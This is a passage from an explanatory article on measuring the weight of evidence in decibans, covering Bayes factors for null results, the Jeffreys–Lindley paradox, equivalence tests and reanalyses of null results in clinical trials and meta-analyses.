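| 0.5 | −4.1 | 28% |
| 1.0 | −6.9 | 17% |

The data are the same in every row. When τ is 1.0, a third of the predicted effects exceed one standard deviation, and these effects fit the data so badly that they add almost nothing to the average. Once τ is much larger than the standard error, each further doubling of τ moves the weight about 3 decibans towards no effect. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) notes that with an infinitely wide alternative, a Bayesian will choose the null hypothesis whatever the data.

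This is the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, named after Harold Jeffreys and the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. It also appears when the width stays fixed and the sample grows. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, imagine two trials of a reading app. In the first, with 100 pupils per group, app users score 0.30 standard deviations higher. In the second, with 10,000 per group, they score 0.03 higher. Both trials have a p-value of 0.034. With τ at 0.5, the small trial gives +3.4 decibans and the large one −5.7, because an effect of 0.03 is much closer to zero than to most effects the alternative predicts.

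Lovric proves that for any significant result, some values of τ make the data favour the effect and larger ones make them favour no effect. In one example, with 50 observations and z = 2.0, an analyst who sets τ to 0.8 gets +0.8 decibans, and one who sets it to 1.5 gets −1.7. The two analysts' alternatives predict effects of different sizes, and neither weight would move a belief of 50% by more than ten percentage points, but Lovric considers this a conflict within Bayesian inference because both analysts test "identical hypotheses". A more worrying example has 5,000 observations and z = 1.96. The weight falls from +2.1 decibans at τ = 0.05 to −13.2 at τ = 2, so a careless choice of τ could make a barely significant result look like strong evidence for no effect.

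The same proof limits how far a null result can favour an effect. If z is between −1 and 1 (a p-value above 0.32), the data favour "no effect" whatever the alternative's width. If the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.32, the data favour the effect when the alternative is narrow enough, but by at most 3.2 decibans.

### Taking the scale from theory or earlier data

The psychologist Zoltan Dienes offers a way to choose the width for a reason. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, advises researchers to work out roughly how large the effect would be if their theory were true, using earlier studies or other conditions of the same experiment. The shape of the alternative depends on what they know:

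- If they know only a maximum, they treat every effect from zero to that maximum as equally likely.
- If they know a typical size, they use half of a normal curve, starting at zero, with the typical size as its standard deviation. Small effects are then the most likely.
- If they know a typical size and have no reason to think smaller effects more likely, they centre a normal curve on it, with a standard deviation of half that size.

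One of his examples, simplified from a real experiment, tests whether a bad mood impairs learning. People in a neutral mood answer 70% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%, so a bad mood can lower the score by at most 20 points. Suppose people in a bad mood score 65%, with a standard error of 10 points on the difference. The weight is −0.5 decibans, which is almost no evidence either way. If the two groups score the same, the weight is still only −2.2. If the bad-mood group scores 5 points higher than the neutral group, the weight is −3.7, and halving the standard error would bring that to −8.0.

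Dienes applies the method to a trial in which 93 people with depression received either cognitive behavioural therapy or process-experiential therapy, which focuses on emotions. Scores on a depression questionnaire fell by 12.5 points with cognitive behavioural therapy and 11.5 with process-experiential therapy, a non-significant difference. If process-experiential therapy were useless, the difference would be about 13 points, so Dienes uses that as the maximum. The theory that cognitive behavioural therapy is better then gets a weight of −4.4 decibans, which is evidence against it. If the theory instead allows either therapy to be better, by up to its full benefit, the weight is −5.4 decibans.

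Dienes prefers this method to power analysis for two reasons. Power doesn't depend on the estimated effect, and calculating it properly requires the smallest effect that would matter, which may be the hardest part of a theory to specify. Confidence intervals use the estimate, but concluding from one that an effect is absent still requires that smallest effect. The Bayes factor depends much more on a typical or maximum effect size, which can often be estimated from other data.

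He illustrates the difference with footballers who imagine taking kicks for 20 minutes a day. Real practice adds 12 goals per 100 kicks, which he uses as the maximum gain from imagining, and half a goal might be the smallest gain worth having. Imagining adds 0.4 goals, with a standard error of 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 2.4, so it doesn't rule out a worthwhile gain. The Bayes factor is 0.15 (−8.2 decibans) if the range of possible gains starts at zero and 0.11 (−9.6 decibans) if it starts at half a goal.

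Dienes counts this in favour of the Bayes factor, but almost all of that weight comes from the large gains the theory allows. By the exact-weight formula, the data slightly favour a gain of half a goal over none, by 0.3 decibans. They are good evidence against the theory that imagining could be worth anything up to 12 goals, but they don't settle whether it is worth one goal. Dienes accepts that intervals are the better tool when the smallest worthwhile effect is easy to state and the maximum effect is not.

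He also says that researchers must not take the scale from the estimate they are testing, and that they should check that other reasonable shapes lead to the same conclusion. In one recognition test, people score 5 points above chance with a standard error of 2.6, which just misses significance. The typical-size curve and the flat range from 0 to 20 both give +3.0 decibans, and the half-normal curve gives +4.4. With all three shapes, this null result mildly favours the effect, and the researchers need more data.

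### The dispute over default alternatives

Most researchers skip this work and use their software's default alternative. Two popular programs use a Cauchy curve with a scale of 0.707, which resembles a normal curve but has much heavier tails. This gives a 50% probability to effects larger than 0.707 standard deviations in either direction, which is bigger than many effects in psychology.

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn objects that users of this default are really asking whether the effect is zero or "biggish". In *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* (2015), he simulated studies with 50% power and found that the test wrongly supported the null hypothesis about 5% of the time when the true effect was 0.64, and about 25% of the time when it was 0.28. He also applied the test to an experiment in which Facebook showed users pictures of friends who had voted.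 Voting rose by 0.39% (p = 0.02), which could matter in an election, but the default Bayes factor was 35 to 1 for no effect, or −15.4 decibans.

*Hyp-Chart, the Missing Link Between P-values and Bayes Factors* (2019) gives a second demonstration, with an estimated effect of 0.15 standard deviations. With 150 people per group, the default Bayes factor is below 1/3, which by convention supports the null hypothesis, yet the same data favour an effect of 0.2 over zero by 2.1 to 1, or 3.3 decibans. With 750 per group and the same estimate, the default Bayes factor favours an effect by 5.7 decibans, and the data favour 0.2 over zero by 16.3.

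In *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers* (2019), Simonsohn reports that all ten papers used a default alternative, mostly to argue that a null result supported the null hypothesis. One measured the pointing errors of 16 people and reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 for no effect, or −6.2 decibans, although the confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 0.67 standard deviations. Another tested whether children return a favour. In 28% of cases, they gave a sticker to the character who had earlier given them one, against 25% expected by chance, and the confidence interval excluded anything above 32%. The weight was −7.2 decibans. The two weights differ by only one deciban, although only the first study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

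The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack similarly argues in *How Can We Interpret Inferences with Bayesian Hypothesis Tests?* that a Bayes factor for no effect is evidence against only the specific alternative it was compared with. He compares users of wide alternatives to a scientist who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that the sea contains no smaller fish. He calculates that if the alternative is a Cauchy curve with a scale of 1 and the threshold is 3 to 1, a study that measures 25 people against a fixed standard supports the null hypothesis whenever its estimate is below 0.256 standard deviations. With 1,000 people, the estimate has to be below 0.071. If the scale is 0.4 and the threshold 5 to 1, even an estimate of exactly zero from 25 people doesn't support the null hypothesis.

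Simonsohn showed a draft of his first post to three Bayesians. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with it entirely, but pointed out that many Bayesians never compute Bayes factors. Wagenmakers suggested, in effect, that anyone who objects to the default should state a better alternative. That answers the complaint about Bayes factors in general, but not the one about how researchers use them, since none of the ten papers had replaced the default.

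The smallest effect that would matter is not always a good replacement. With 63 people in each group, it is hard to distinguish an effect of 0.1 from zero, and comparing those two would not test a theory that predicts larger effects.

The more useful reply is to state the alternative and then vary it. According to *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026), guidelines for reporting Bayesian analyses regularly call for this check. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) goes further and proposes reporting a continuous curve of Bayes factors across effect sizes. Simonsohn's "Hyp-Chart" is a similar curve of likelihood ratios, comparing each possible effect with zero. The two proposals come from opposite sides of the dispute, but either would let readers find the weight of evidence for the effect they care about.

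### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

Someone deciding whether to buy a reading app may care whether its effect is large enough to matter, not whether it is exactly zero. An equivalence test addresses that question. The researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, Δ, preferably before they see the data. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject effects of Δ or more and one to reject effects of −Δ or less. If both tests reject, the researchers conclude that the true effect lies between −Δ and Δ.

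With α at 0.05, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ, so checking the interval gives the same answer. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each one-sided test leaves 5% in a single tail. For the estimate of 0.1 from the 63-person groups, the 90% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.39. If Δ is 0.2, the study has shown neither that there is an effect nor that any effect is negligible. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, the study would need about 136 people per group to pass the equivalence test.

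A declaration of equivalence also has a weight. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of declaring equivalence if the true effect is zero, and a 5% chance if it is Δ. A declaration of equivalence is then worth −12.0 decibans for Δ against zero, equal in size and opposite in sign to the weight of a significant result in an ordinary study with 80% power. Such a test needs about 430 people per group if Δ is 0.2.

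A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter. In Patra and Jha's larger trial, the 90% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.053, well inside their limit of 0.2, so the app probably helps but not enough to justify buying it. They warn against confusing this conclusion with a Bayes factor for an effect of exactly zero. The trial's evidence favours zero over a broad range of effects (−5.7 decibans), but it favours an effect of 0.03 over zero by 9.8 decibans, calculated with the exact-weight formula.

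Bayesians can also ask whether an effect is negligible. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing the exact zero with an interval, and using one prior for all effect sizes, avoids the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For the 63-person groups, a normal prior with τ at 0.5 gives a 70% probability that the true difference is smaller than 0.2. Doubling τ lowers that only to 68%, and making it infinite lowers it to 67%. These are probabilities after the study, not weights of evidence. A wider prior starts with less probability inside the interval, so the study has to shift belief further to reach a similar final probability.

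The remaining difficulty is choosing Δ. In *Accepting the Null* (2015), Simonsohn prefers to judge a replication by whether it rules out effects large enough for the original study to have detected. Another approach compares zero with the effect that a Bayesian would expect given the original result. The two can disagree, as they did for an original study of 99 people that found a very large effect of 2.14 standard deviations and a replication with only 14 people that found 0.26. The replication was too small to rule out effects that the original could have detected, so it was inconclusive by Simonsohn's criterion. By the Bayesian comparison it strongly supported no effect, because 0.26 is much closer to zero than to 2.14.

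### One dataset, several answers

*Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) applies several of these methods to one simulated trial of meditation for back pain. Each group has 332 patients, who rate their pain on a 100 mm scale. Over eight weeks, pain falls by 2.30 mm in the meditation group and 0.39 mm in the control group. The difference of 1.91 mm has a standard error of 1.16 mm and a p-value of 0.101, well above the paper's strict α of 0.01.

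For the equivalence test, they set Δ at 9 mm, the difference at which patients report feeling slightly better. At α = 0.01 the test uses the 98% interval, which runs from −0.8 to 4.6 mm, where positive values favour meditation. This is well inside ±9 mm, so the test rules out a benefit of 9 mm or more. Their Bayesian 95% interval, from −0.3 to 4.2 mm, leads to the same conclusion.

For the Bayes factor, Harms and Lakens assume that meditation would work about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy, whose effect a review of earlier trials had put at 0.62 standard deviations. Their alternative hypothesis is a normal curve centred on that effect, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The data favour no effect over this alternative by 2.95 to 1, which is −4.7 decibans for the alternative. A reader who started at 50% should still give the alternative a probability of 25%, and they call for more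 data.

Both analyses depend on choices that could reasonably have been different. Harms and Lakens planned the sample size around a smallest worthwhile effect of 0.30 standard deviations, only about 4.5 mm. With that as Δ, the equivalence test narrowly fails. The 0.37 is half the width of the review's confidence interval, about twice its standard error. Using the standard error instead would make the weight −11.2 decibans, because the alternative would include fewer of the small benefits that fit the data.

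| Comparison | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from zero | Significance test, α = 0.01 | Not significant, p = 0.101 |
| A difference of 9 mm or more | Equivalence test, α = 0.01 | Excluded, p < 0.001 |
| A difference of 4.5 mm or more | Equivalence test, α = 0.01 | Not excluded, p = 0.013 |
| A benefit like that of cognitive behavioural therapy, against zero | Bayes factor | −4.7 decibans |
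| A small benefit, on a scale of 3 mm, against zero | Bayes factor | +3.4 decibans |

The last row uses Dienes's half-normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 3 mm. For someone who expected meditation to help only slightly, this null result is weak evidence that it helps, even though the same data rule out a benefit that most patients would notice.

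## How much evidence do published null results carry?

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers normally have to state the treatment effect they used to choose the number of patients. Readers can therefore calculate how strongly a published null result counts against the benefit the trial was designed to detect. *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (Perneger and Gayet-Ageron, 2023) reports this calculation for a year of trials in six leading medical journals.

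### A year of trials in six journals

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron read 431 reports of randomised trials from 2021 in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *PLoS Medicine*. They excluded early-phase trials and those meant to show only that a treatment is no worse than another. Of the 349 trials left, 162 (46%) had a null result for at least one primary outcome, the outcome a trial is mainly designed to test. They then excluded 32 of these 162 because they gave no confidence interval or no planned effect. The remaining 130 trials had 169 null results, of which 76 were for drugs, vaccines or supplements and 76 for treatments such as surgery, devices and exercise.

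For each result, they took the planned effect from the sample-size calculation and applied the exact-weight formula. Their ratios have "no effect" in the numerator, so a ratio of 100 is −20 decibans for the planned effect. The median ratio was 115.6, or −20.6 decibans. A result of that weight lowers a 50% belief in the planned effect to 0.9%, and a 90% belief to 7%.

| Weight for the planned effect | Null results | Share | 50% becomes |
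|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 15 | 9% | 50% to 83% |
| 0 to −10 | 37 | 22% | 9% to 50% |
| −10 to −20 | 29 | 17% | 1% to 9% |
| −20 to −30 | 38 | 22% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Beyond −30 | 50 | 30% | below 0.1% |

The median is about what carefully planned trials would produce if most of these treatments had no effect. When a treatment has no effect, a null result typically has an estimate near zero, which carries −17.0 decibans in a trial with 80% power and −22.8 in one with 90%.

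P-values were almost no help in telling strong null results from weak ones. Their rank correlation with the likelihood ratios was 0.16. The likelihood ratio favoured no effect by more than 100 to 1 in 45% of results with p between 0.05 and 0.25, and in 50% of those with p above 0.75. One reason is that the p-value takes no account of the planned effect. A two-sided p-value also doesn't show whether the estimate was in the direction of benefit or harm.

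Confidence intervals were more useful. In 39 cases the 95% interval included the planned effect, and the weights ranged from +7.0 to −7.9 decibans. The formula limits such a null result to 8.3 decibans in either direction. In the other 130 cases the interval excluded the planned effect, and every result favoured no effect, by 4.8 to 1,460 decibans (a ratio of 10¹⁴⁶ at the top of the range). A reader can therefore learn a good deal without a calculator by checking whether the planned effect lies inside the interval.

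### A null result that favoured the treatment

The result most favourable to a treatment came from a trial of fetal surgery. Some fetuses have a hole in the diaphragm that lets abdominal organs press on the lungs, and surgeons can temporarily block the windpipe to help the lungs grow. The trial compared this operation with expectant care, which means monitoring the pregnancy without operating. The researchers had planned for survival to rise from 55% to 75%, a ratio of 1.36. They observed a ratio of 1.27, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.63:

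standard error = (ln 1.63 − ln 0.99) / 3.92 = 0.127

z = ln 1.27 / 0.127 = 1.88

A = ln 1.36 / 0.127 = 2.42

exact weight = 4.34 × (1.88 × 2.42 − 2.42²/2) = +7.0 decibans

The data favour the planned benefit over no benefit by 5 to 1, although the p-value is about 0.06. Knowing only that the result was not significant would have given −4.7 decibans, which wrongly suggests that the data favour no benefit. A sceptic who had given the planned benefit a 20% chance against no benefit should now give it 56%.

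Perneger and Gayet-Ageron later worked with Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues on a Bayesian reanalysis of the same 169 results, *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (2026). It gives a 97% probability that the operation improves survival to discharge, and an 86% probability that the improvement exceeds 5 percentage points. The trial's published conclusion was that it "did not show a significant benefit", and that the operation raised the risks of premature birth and of the waters breaking early. Efthimiou and colleagues call it highly questionable to dismiss the survival evidence on those grounds, and warn that doing so could lead to deaths.

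The verdict is a poor reason to dismiss the evidence, but the 97% is easy to misread. It is the probability of any benefit rather than any harm, under a prior that treats all effects, good and bad, as equally likely. The odds are 32 to 1, or 15 decibans, about twice the weight of evidence for the planned benefit over no benefit. Someone who thinks the operation may do nothing should use the smaller weight.

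The same caution applies to their count of all 169 results, in which 26 (15%) had a more than 90% probability of benefit. With that prior, a result reaches 90% when z is 1.28, where the data favour even the best-fitting effect size over zero by only 3.6 decibans. Among the 113 outcomes measured as ratios, the number above 90% fell only from 23 to 20 under a prior they describe as heavily sceptical. But that prior still gives a 43% chance that the true ratio is below 0.70 or above 1.43, which few sceptics would accept.

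### How much depends on the planned effect

Researchers have a reason to plan for a large effect, because a trial designed to detect one needs fewer patients. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron acknowledge that investigators may overstate the expected effect to fit their budget, and that a moderately favourable result would then appear to be strong evidence for "no effect".

If the estimate is exactly zero, the weight is −2.17 × A² decibans, where A is the assumed effect in standard errors. Halving the assumed effect therefore cuts the weight to a quarter. If the researchers planned for an effect three standard errors from zero, the weight is −19.5 decibans. If they had planned for half that effect and obtained the same data, it would be −4.9 decibans.

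The table applies this to the seven trials that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron use as examples. The last column is for an effect half the planned size, with ratios halved on the logarithmic scale.

| Treatment | Estimate (95% interval) | Planned effect | Weight for the planned effect | Weight for half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal surgery | Survival ratio 1.27 (0.99 to 1.63) | 1.36 | +7.0 | +6.7 |
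| Celecoxib for colon cancer | Hazard ratio 0.89 (0.76 to 1.03) | 0.79 | −0.2 | +4.9 |
| Pressure-guided care for heart failure | Hazard ratio 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05) | 0.70 | −9.8 | +3.8 |
| Checking for lung clots in chronic lung disease | 0.5 points more events (−6.2 to 7.3) | 10 points fewer | −20.1 | −5.5 |
| Progressive exercise for shoulder pain | 0.66 points lower (4.52 lower to 3.20 higher) | 8 points lower | −29.9 | −6.0 |
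| Chlorhexidine instead of iodine before surgery | Infection ratio 0.97 (0.82 to 1.14) | 0.67 | −41.8 | −8.6 |
| Omega-3 to prevent depression | 0.03 points higher (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.5 points lower | −1,460 | −404 |

The celecoxib and heart failure trials found nearly the same thing, but their weights differ by almost 10 decibans because the heart failure researchers had hoped for more. If they had planned for the celecoxib trial's hazard ratio of 0.79, their result would have been worth +1.3 decibans. Three of the other trials change from strong or overwhelming evidence against the planned effect to fairly modest evidence against half of it. Only the omega-3 trial remains decisive, since its interval is so narrow that the planned effect is more than 24 standard errors from zero. (No normal curve is reliable that far out, so its two figures mean only "very strong".)

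*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) provides indirect evidence that planned effects are usually optimistic. It uses results from 23,747 randomised trials in the database of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Each trial's z is its true effect in standard errors plus random noise with a variance of 1, so van Zwet and colleagues could estimate the size of the true effects by subtracting this noise from the spread of the observed z-values.

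The median true effect was 0.84 standard errors. In a trial planned to have 80% power, the assumed effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, so if the trials were as precise as planned, a typical treatment had about 30% of the planned effect. The median power to detect the true effect was 13%, and about 88% of the trials had less than 80% power. Sample-size calculations aim for high power against an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments turn out to do less, so van Zwet and colleagues do not conclude that the calculations were mistaken. Slow recruitment and unexpectedly varied patients may also have lowered the power.

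Suppose a trial is planned around an effect of 2.8 standard errors, but the true effect is 0.84. On average, its result provides −6.8 decibans of evidence for the planned effect over no effect, and +1.5 for the true effect over no effect. A trial can therefore provide good evidence against the benefit its researchers hoped for even when a smaller benefit is real.

This weakens a recommendation in Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's survey that research on a treatment should probably stop when the ratio exceeds 100 to 1 in favor of no effect. The recommendation is reasonable if nobody would want a smaller benefit than the planned one. But for a cheap treatment of a deadly disease, half the planned benefit could easily be worth having, and the lung-clot trial, with a ratio of 103, provides only 5.5 decibans of evidence against a benefit of that size.

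Perneger and Gayet-Ageron list two other limitations. Their sample illustrates the method and may not represent null results in general. They also note that some readers may object to comparing just two effect sizes when the true effect could be neither, but reply that the two are natural reference points, fixed in advance, and that anyone who prefers another alternative can put it into the formula.

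In *Revisiting the Analogy Between Clinical Trials and Diagnostic Tests*, an editorial published with the survey, Lewis and Viele (2023) return to Browner and Newman's 1987 comparison. They add that a diagnostic test's sensitivity can depend on how ill the patients are (spectrum bias), much as a trial's power depends on the size of the true benefit.

### Reanalyses with other alternatives

An earlier reanalysis, *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018), used a default Bayes factor for comparing proportions rather than planned effects. Of the 207 original articles in the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 45 had abstracts that reported a null result for a primary outcome, and 36 of these provided the 43 null results that could be reanalysed. All 43 favoured no effect, by between 3.8 and 27.5 decibans. The p-value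 explained only 8% of the variation in these weights, while sample size predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.72.

Two of the trials have p-values near 0.9. In one, doctors removed the blood clot during a procedure to open a blocked heart artery, and 347 of 5,033 patients died, compared with 351 of 5,030 who had the procedure alone. The weight is −18.9 decibans. In the other, basic screening for hidden cancer plus a CT scan missed 5 of 19 cancers, compared with 4 of 14 for basic screening alone. The weight is −4.3 decibans.

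The ranking is clearly right, but the default alternative hypothesis inflates the numbers. It treats every pair of rates between 0% and 100% as equally likely, which implies an average difference of 33 percentage points between the groups. When only 7% of patients die, no treatment can save 33 in 100. The exact-weight formula gives the clot-removal trial −14.6 decibans when the alternative is a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the death rate (a fifth of the deaths), and −3.2 when it is a fall of 0.7 points. The second trial provides only about 1 deciban against the claim that the scan halves the number of missed cancers.

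The wide alternative also helps explain why none of the 43 results favoured an effect, whereas 9% did in the 2021 survey. Hoekstra and colleagues say their figures are not definitive, but they expect the evidence to remain strong and highly variable across a broad range of alternatives.

Null results from laboratory research look much weaker. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated experiments from well-known cancer papers, including 15 effects it treated as null results. It counted a repetition as successful if neither the original nor the new result was significant, and 11 of the 15 passed. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) object in *Replication of null results* that anyone can pass this test by running a study too small to detect an effect.

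Pawel and colleagues instead required a Bayes factor of at least 3 for no effect (−4.8 decibans) in both studies, and only 1 of the 15 pairs qualified. Their alternative was a very wide normal curve, with only as much information as a single observation. A wide alternative usually makes null results look stronger, yet most of these pairs still fell short. Only 4 pairs passed equivalence tests, even when any difference below 0.74 standard deviations counted as negligible.

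Two pairs of studies met the project's criterion but differed in the evidence they carried. In one, the original study and its repetition were fairly large and found small effects, with weights of −7.0 and −6.1 decibans. In the other, both studies were tiny and found large but very uncertain effects, with weights of +0.4 and +2.6 decibans, which slightly favour an effect. The project had counted this second pair as a successful repetition of a null result.

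The project gave each repetition at least 80% power to detect the original estimate. This target is sensible when the original study found an effect but makes little sense when the original estimate was mostly noise. Showing that an effect is negligible also usually takes a larger sample.

The choice of alternative hypothesis matters most in a study of meta-analyses, which pool the estimates of several studies. In *Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios*, Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026) examined 936 meta-analyses with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20, taken from Cochrane reviews published in 2025. They first compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis that the true effect equalled the observed one. By their criteria, 74% of the meta-analyses gave weak evidence for the effect, 26% were inconclusive and none favoured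 no effect.

This outcome was guaranteed, because setting A equal to the observed z always favours the effect. For p-values between 0.20 and 0.05, the weight is +3.6 to +8.3 decibans, whatever the treatment. The 74% therefore describes how the p-values were spread within the chosen range and is not evidence about whether the treatments work.

Their second analysis is more informative because it fixes the alternative in advance. It compares no effect with conventional small, medium and large effects in 732 of the meta-analyses. The data favoured no effect over a small effect in 20% of them, over a medium effect in 55% and over a large effect in 75%. Most of these null results therefore count against a large effect, even though they came fairly close to significance.

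A companion paper, *Area under the likelihood curve as a measure of evidential weight* (2026), has the same problem in its headline figure. Across 1,108 meta-analyses with p-values in the same range, an average of 94% of the area under the likelihood curve lay on one side of zero. For a normally distributed estimate, that share is always 1 − p/2, so it had to be between 90% and 97.5%. The results from the 854 meta-analyses with a threshold for a worthwhile benefit are more useful. On average, 44% of the area lay beyond a small threshold in the direction of benefit, but only 9% lay beyond a large one.

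### Typical power outside the leading journals

Trials in the leading medical journals are usually large and well funded, so their null results are probably stronger evidence than most. *How large should the next study be?* cites a 2011 review of about 112,000 trials in the Cochrane database, in which the median trial had 91 participants and a quarter had 44 or fewer. With 91 people in two equal groups, a trial has 66% power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and 16% power to detect 0.2. A null result from such a trial provides 4.5 decibans of evidence against the larger difference and 0.5 against the smaller. Even an estimate of exactly zero provides only 2 decibans against a difference of 0.2.

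*The Impact of Study Size on Meta-analyses* (2013) estimates studies' power to detect a 30% reduction in the risk of a bad outcome. Across 14,886 Cochrane meta-analyses containing 77,237 studies, the typical study had 13% power. Only 9% of the meta-analyses included at least two studies with 80% power or more, though 3% of the individual studies had at least 98%. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* reports that median power in psychiatry has risen somewhat but remains far below 80%. Trials that compare two active treatments have especially low power, because researchers rarely enlarge them to detect the smaller difference they should expect.

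Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) made a broader estimate in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, using results from 326,060 abstracts in MEDLINE, the main American index of medical papers. Authors often leave null results out of abstracts, so the researchers fitted their model only to clearly significant results and used it to infer the rest. They estimate that between 5% and 21% of studies have at least 80% power to detect their true effect. The range is wide because they could not trust the data near zero, where most low-powered results would fall.

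*The Certainty Bound* collects older figures for neuroscience and psychology. The table lists the typical values and how much evidence a null result at α = 0.05 would provide.

| Studies | Effect to detect | Median power | Weight of a null verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane trials | The true effect | 13% | −0.4 |
| Studies in Cochrane meta-analyses | A 30% cut in risk | 13% | −0.4 |
| Neuroscience | The pooled estimate from similar studies | 21% | −0.8 |
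| Psychology, 1960 | A medium effect | 46% | −2.5 |
| Psychology, 1984 | A medium effect | 37% | −1.8 |
| Psychology, null results read as confirming the null hypothesis | A medium effect | 25% | −1.0 |

The first row is consistent with the median of −20.6 decibans from the leading journals, because it gives the evidence against an effect as small as the true one, whereas the survey measured the evidence against the effect that researchers had planned for. The second row is a fairer comparison, because trials often plan to detect a benefit of about a 30% cut in risk. For the typical study in that row, a null verdict would lower a 50% belief in such a benefit only to 48%.

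The last row covers psychologists who took a null result as confirmation that there was no effect. Their studies had a median power of 25% to detect a medium effect, so a null result would typically have lowered a 50% belief in such an effect only to 44%.

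## What happens to the weight when studies are combined, selectively reported or badly run?

Weights from independent studies add, as long as every study compares the same two exact hypotheses. Suppose three studies each have 80% power at α = 0.05, and two are significant and one is null. The total is 12.04 + 12.04 − 6.77 = +17.3 decibans, which multiplies the odds of the effect by about 54. A reader who started at 50% should now be 98% sure of the effect, despite the null result.

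Lakens and Etz (2017) argue in *Too True to be Bad* that psychologists are wrong to distrust mixed results. If an effect is real and four studies each have 80% power, all four will be significant only 41% of the time, exactly three will be significant another 41% of the time, and exactly two 15% of the time. Even six studies with 89% power are slightly more likely to give mixed results than six significant ones. At 50% power, roughly what many estimates give for psychology, all six would be significant only 1.6% of the time, so six significant results suggest that some null results are missing.

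Three significant results out of six give +15.8 decibans at 80% power, or 38 to 1 in favour of the effect, even though the results are evenly split. It takes 1.8 null results to cancel one significant result when all the studies have 80% power, 3.6 at 50% and 8.1 at 20%. Weak studies can hardly overturn a strong one, because a null result at 20% power is worth −0.75 decibans and it takes about sixteen of them to cancel a single significant result at 80%.

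Lakens and Etz offer this as a rule of thumb, because counting verdicts ignores the estimates. In a series of 18 experiments on self-control that they mention, only two were significant. Those verdicts give at most +2.3 decibans, assuming a power of 11%, the share of experiments that were significant. Yet a meta-analysis of the full data supported the effect. When the estimates are available, adding exact weights is better.

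### When the sum is wrong

Adding the weights of separate results assumes that the results are independent under each hypothesis. Shared data break this assumption. If researchers test two treatments against one control group of the same size as each treatment group, an unlucky draw of controls shifts both estimates in the same direction. When the two estimates agree and the treatments have the same true effect, the pair carries only a third more weight than one estimate alone, whereas adding would give it twice the weight.

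Shared flaws do more damage. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse police line-ups. Witnesses in experiments picked out the culprit 52% of the time and would pick a given innocent suspect about 13% of the time, so each identification is worth +5.9 decibans. If one line-up in 100 is biased, and 90% of witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty, three unanimous witnesses give +11.8 decibans instead of +17.7. Ten give only +1.5, because ten matching identifications are far more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one. With that failure rate, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had condemned.

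Dependence can also make the combined weight of two pieces of evidence larger than the sum of their separate weights. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, gives the example of a witness whose story would clear the defendant but is odd enough to sound invented. If a second, independent witness tells the same odd story, it becomes hard to explain either account as made up.

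The effect may also differ between studies. The sum of +15.8 decibans from three significant results out of six is correct, but it compares only "an effect everywhere" with "an effect nowhere". If the treatment works in half of all settings, each study has a 42.5% chance of a significant result. The six results favour this third hypothesis over "an effect everywhere" by 5.5 decibans, so it fits best of the three.

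When the alternative covers a range of effects, the decibans from separate studies can't simply be added, even if the studies are independent. The first study changes how probable each effect in the range is, and the second has to be weighed using those updated probabilities. Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* gives an invented example with ten pairs of patients, in which one of each pair gets chiropractic treatment and the other a sham. The treated patient does better in each of the first five pairs, and the sham patient does better in each of the last five. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely under the alternative, each batch on its own gives +7.3 decibans for a difference, and adding them gives +14.5. All the data together give −4.3, because five out of ten is the expected result if there is no difference.

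The mistake is to weigh the second batch as if the first had not been seen. After five successes, the alternative predicts mostly successes, so five failures then count against it by 11.6 decibans. The first batch gave +7.3, so the correct total is 7.3 − 11.6 = −4.3 decibans.

Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, use this to judge a replication by subtracting the weight of the original study from the weight of all the data together. In one original experiment, golfers who heard that their ball was lucky holed 65% of their putts, against 48% for the others (p = 0.042). With a default alternative, that result is worth +2.6 decibans. A replication with 124 people found a difference of two percentage points. The combined data give −5.0 decibans, so the replication contributed −7.6.

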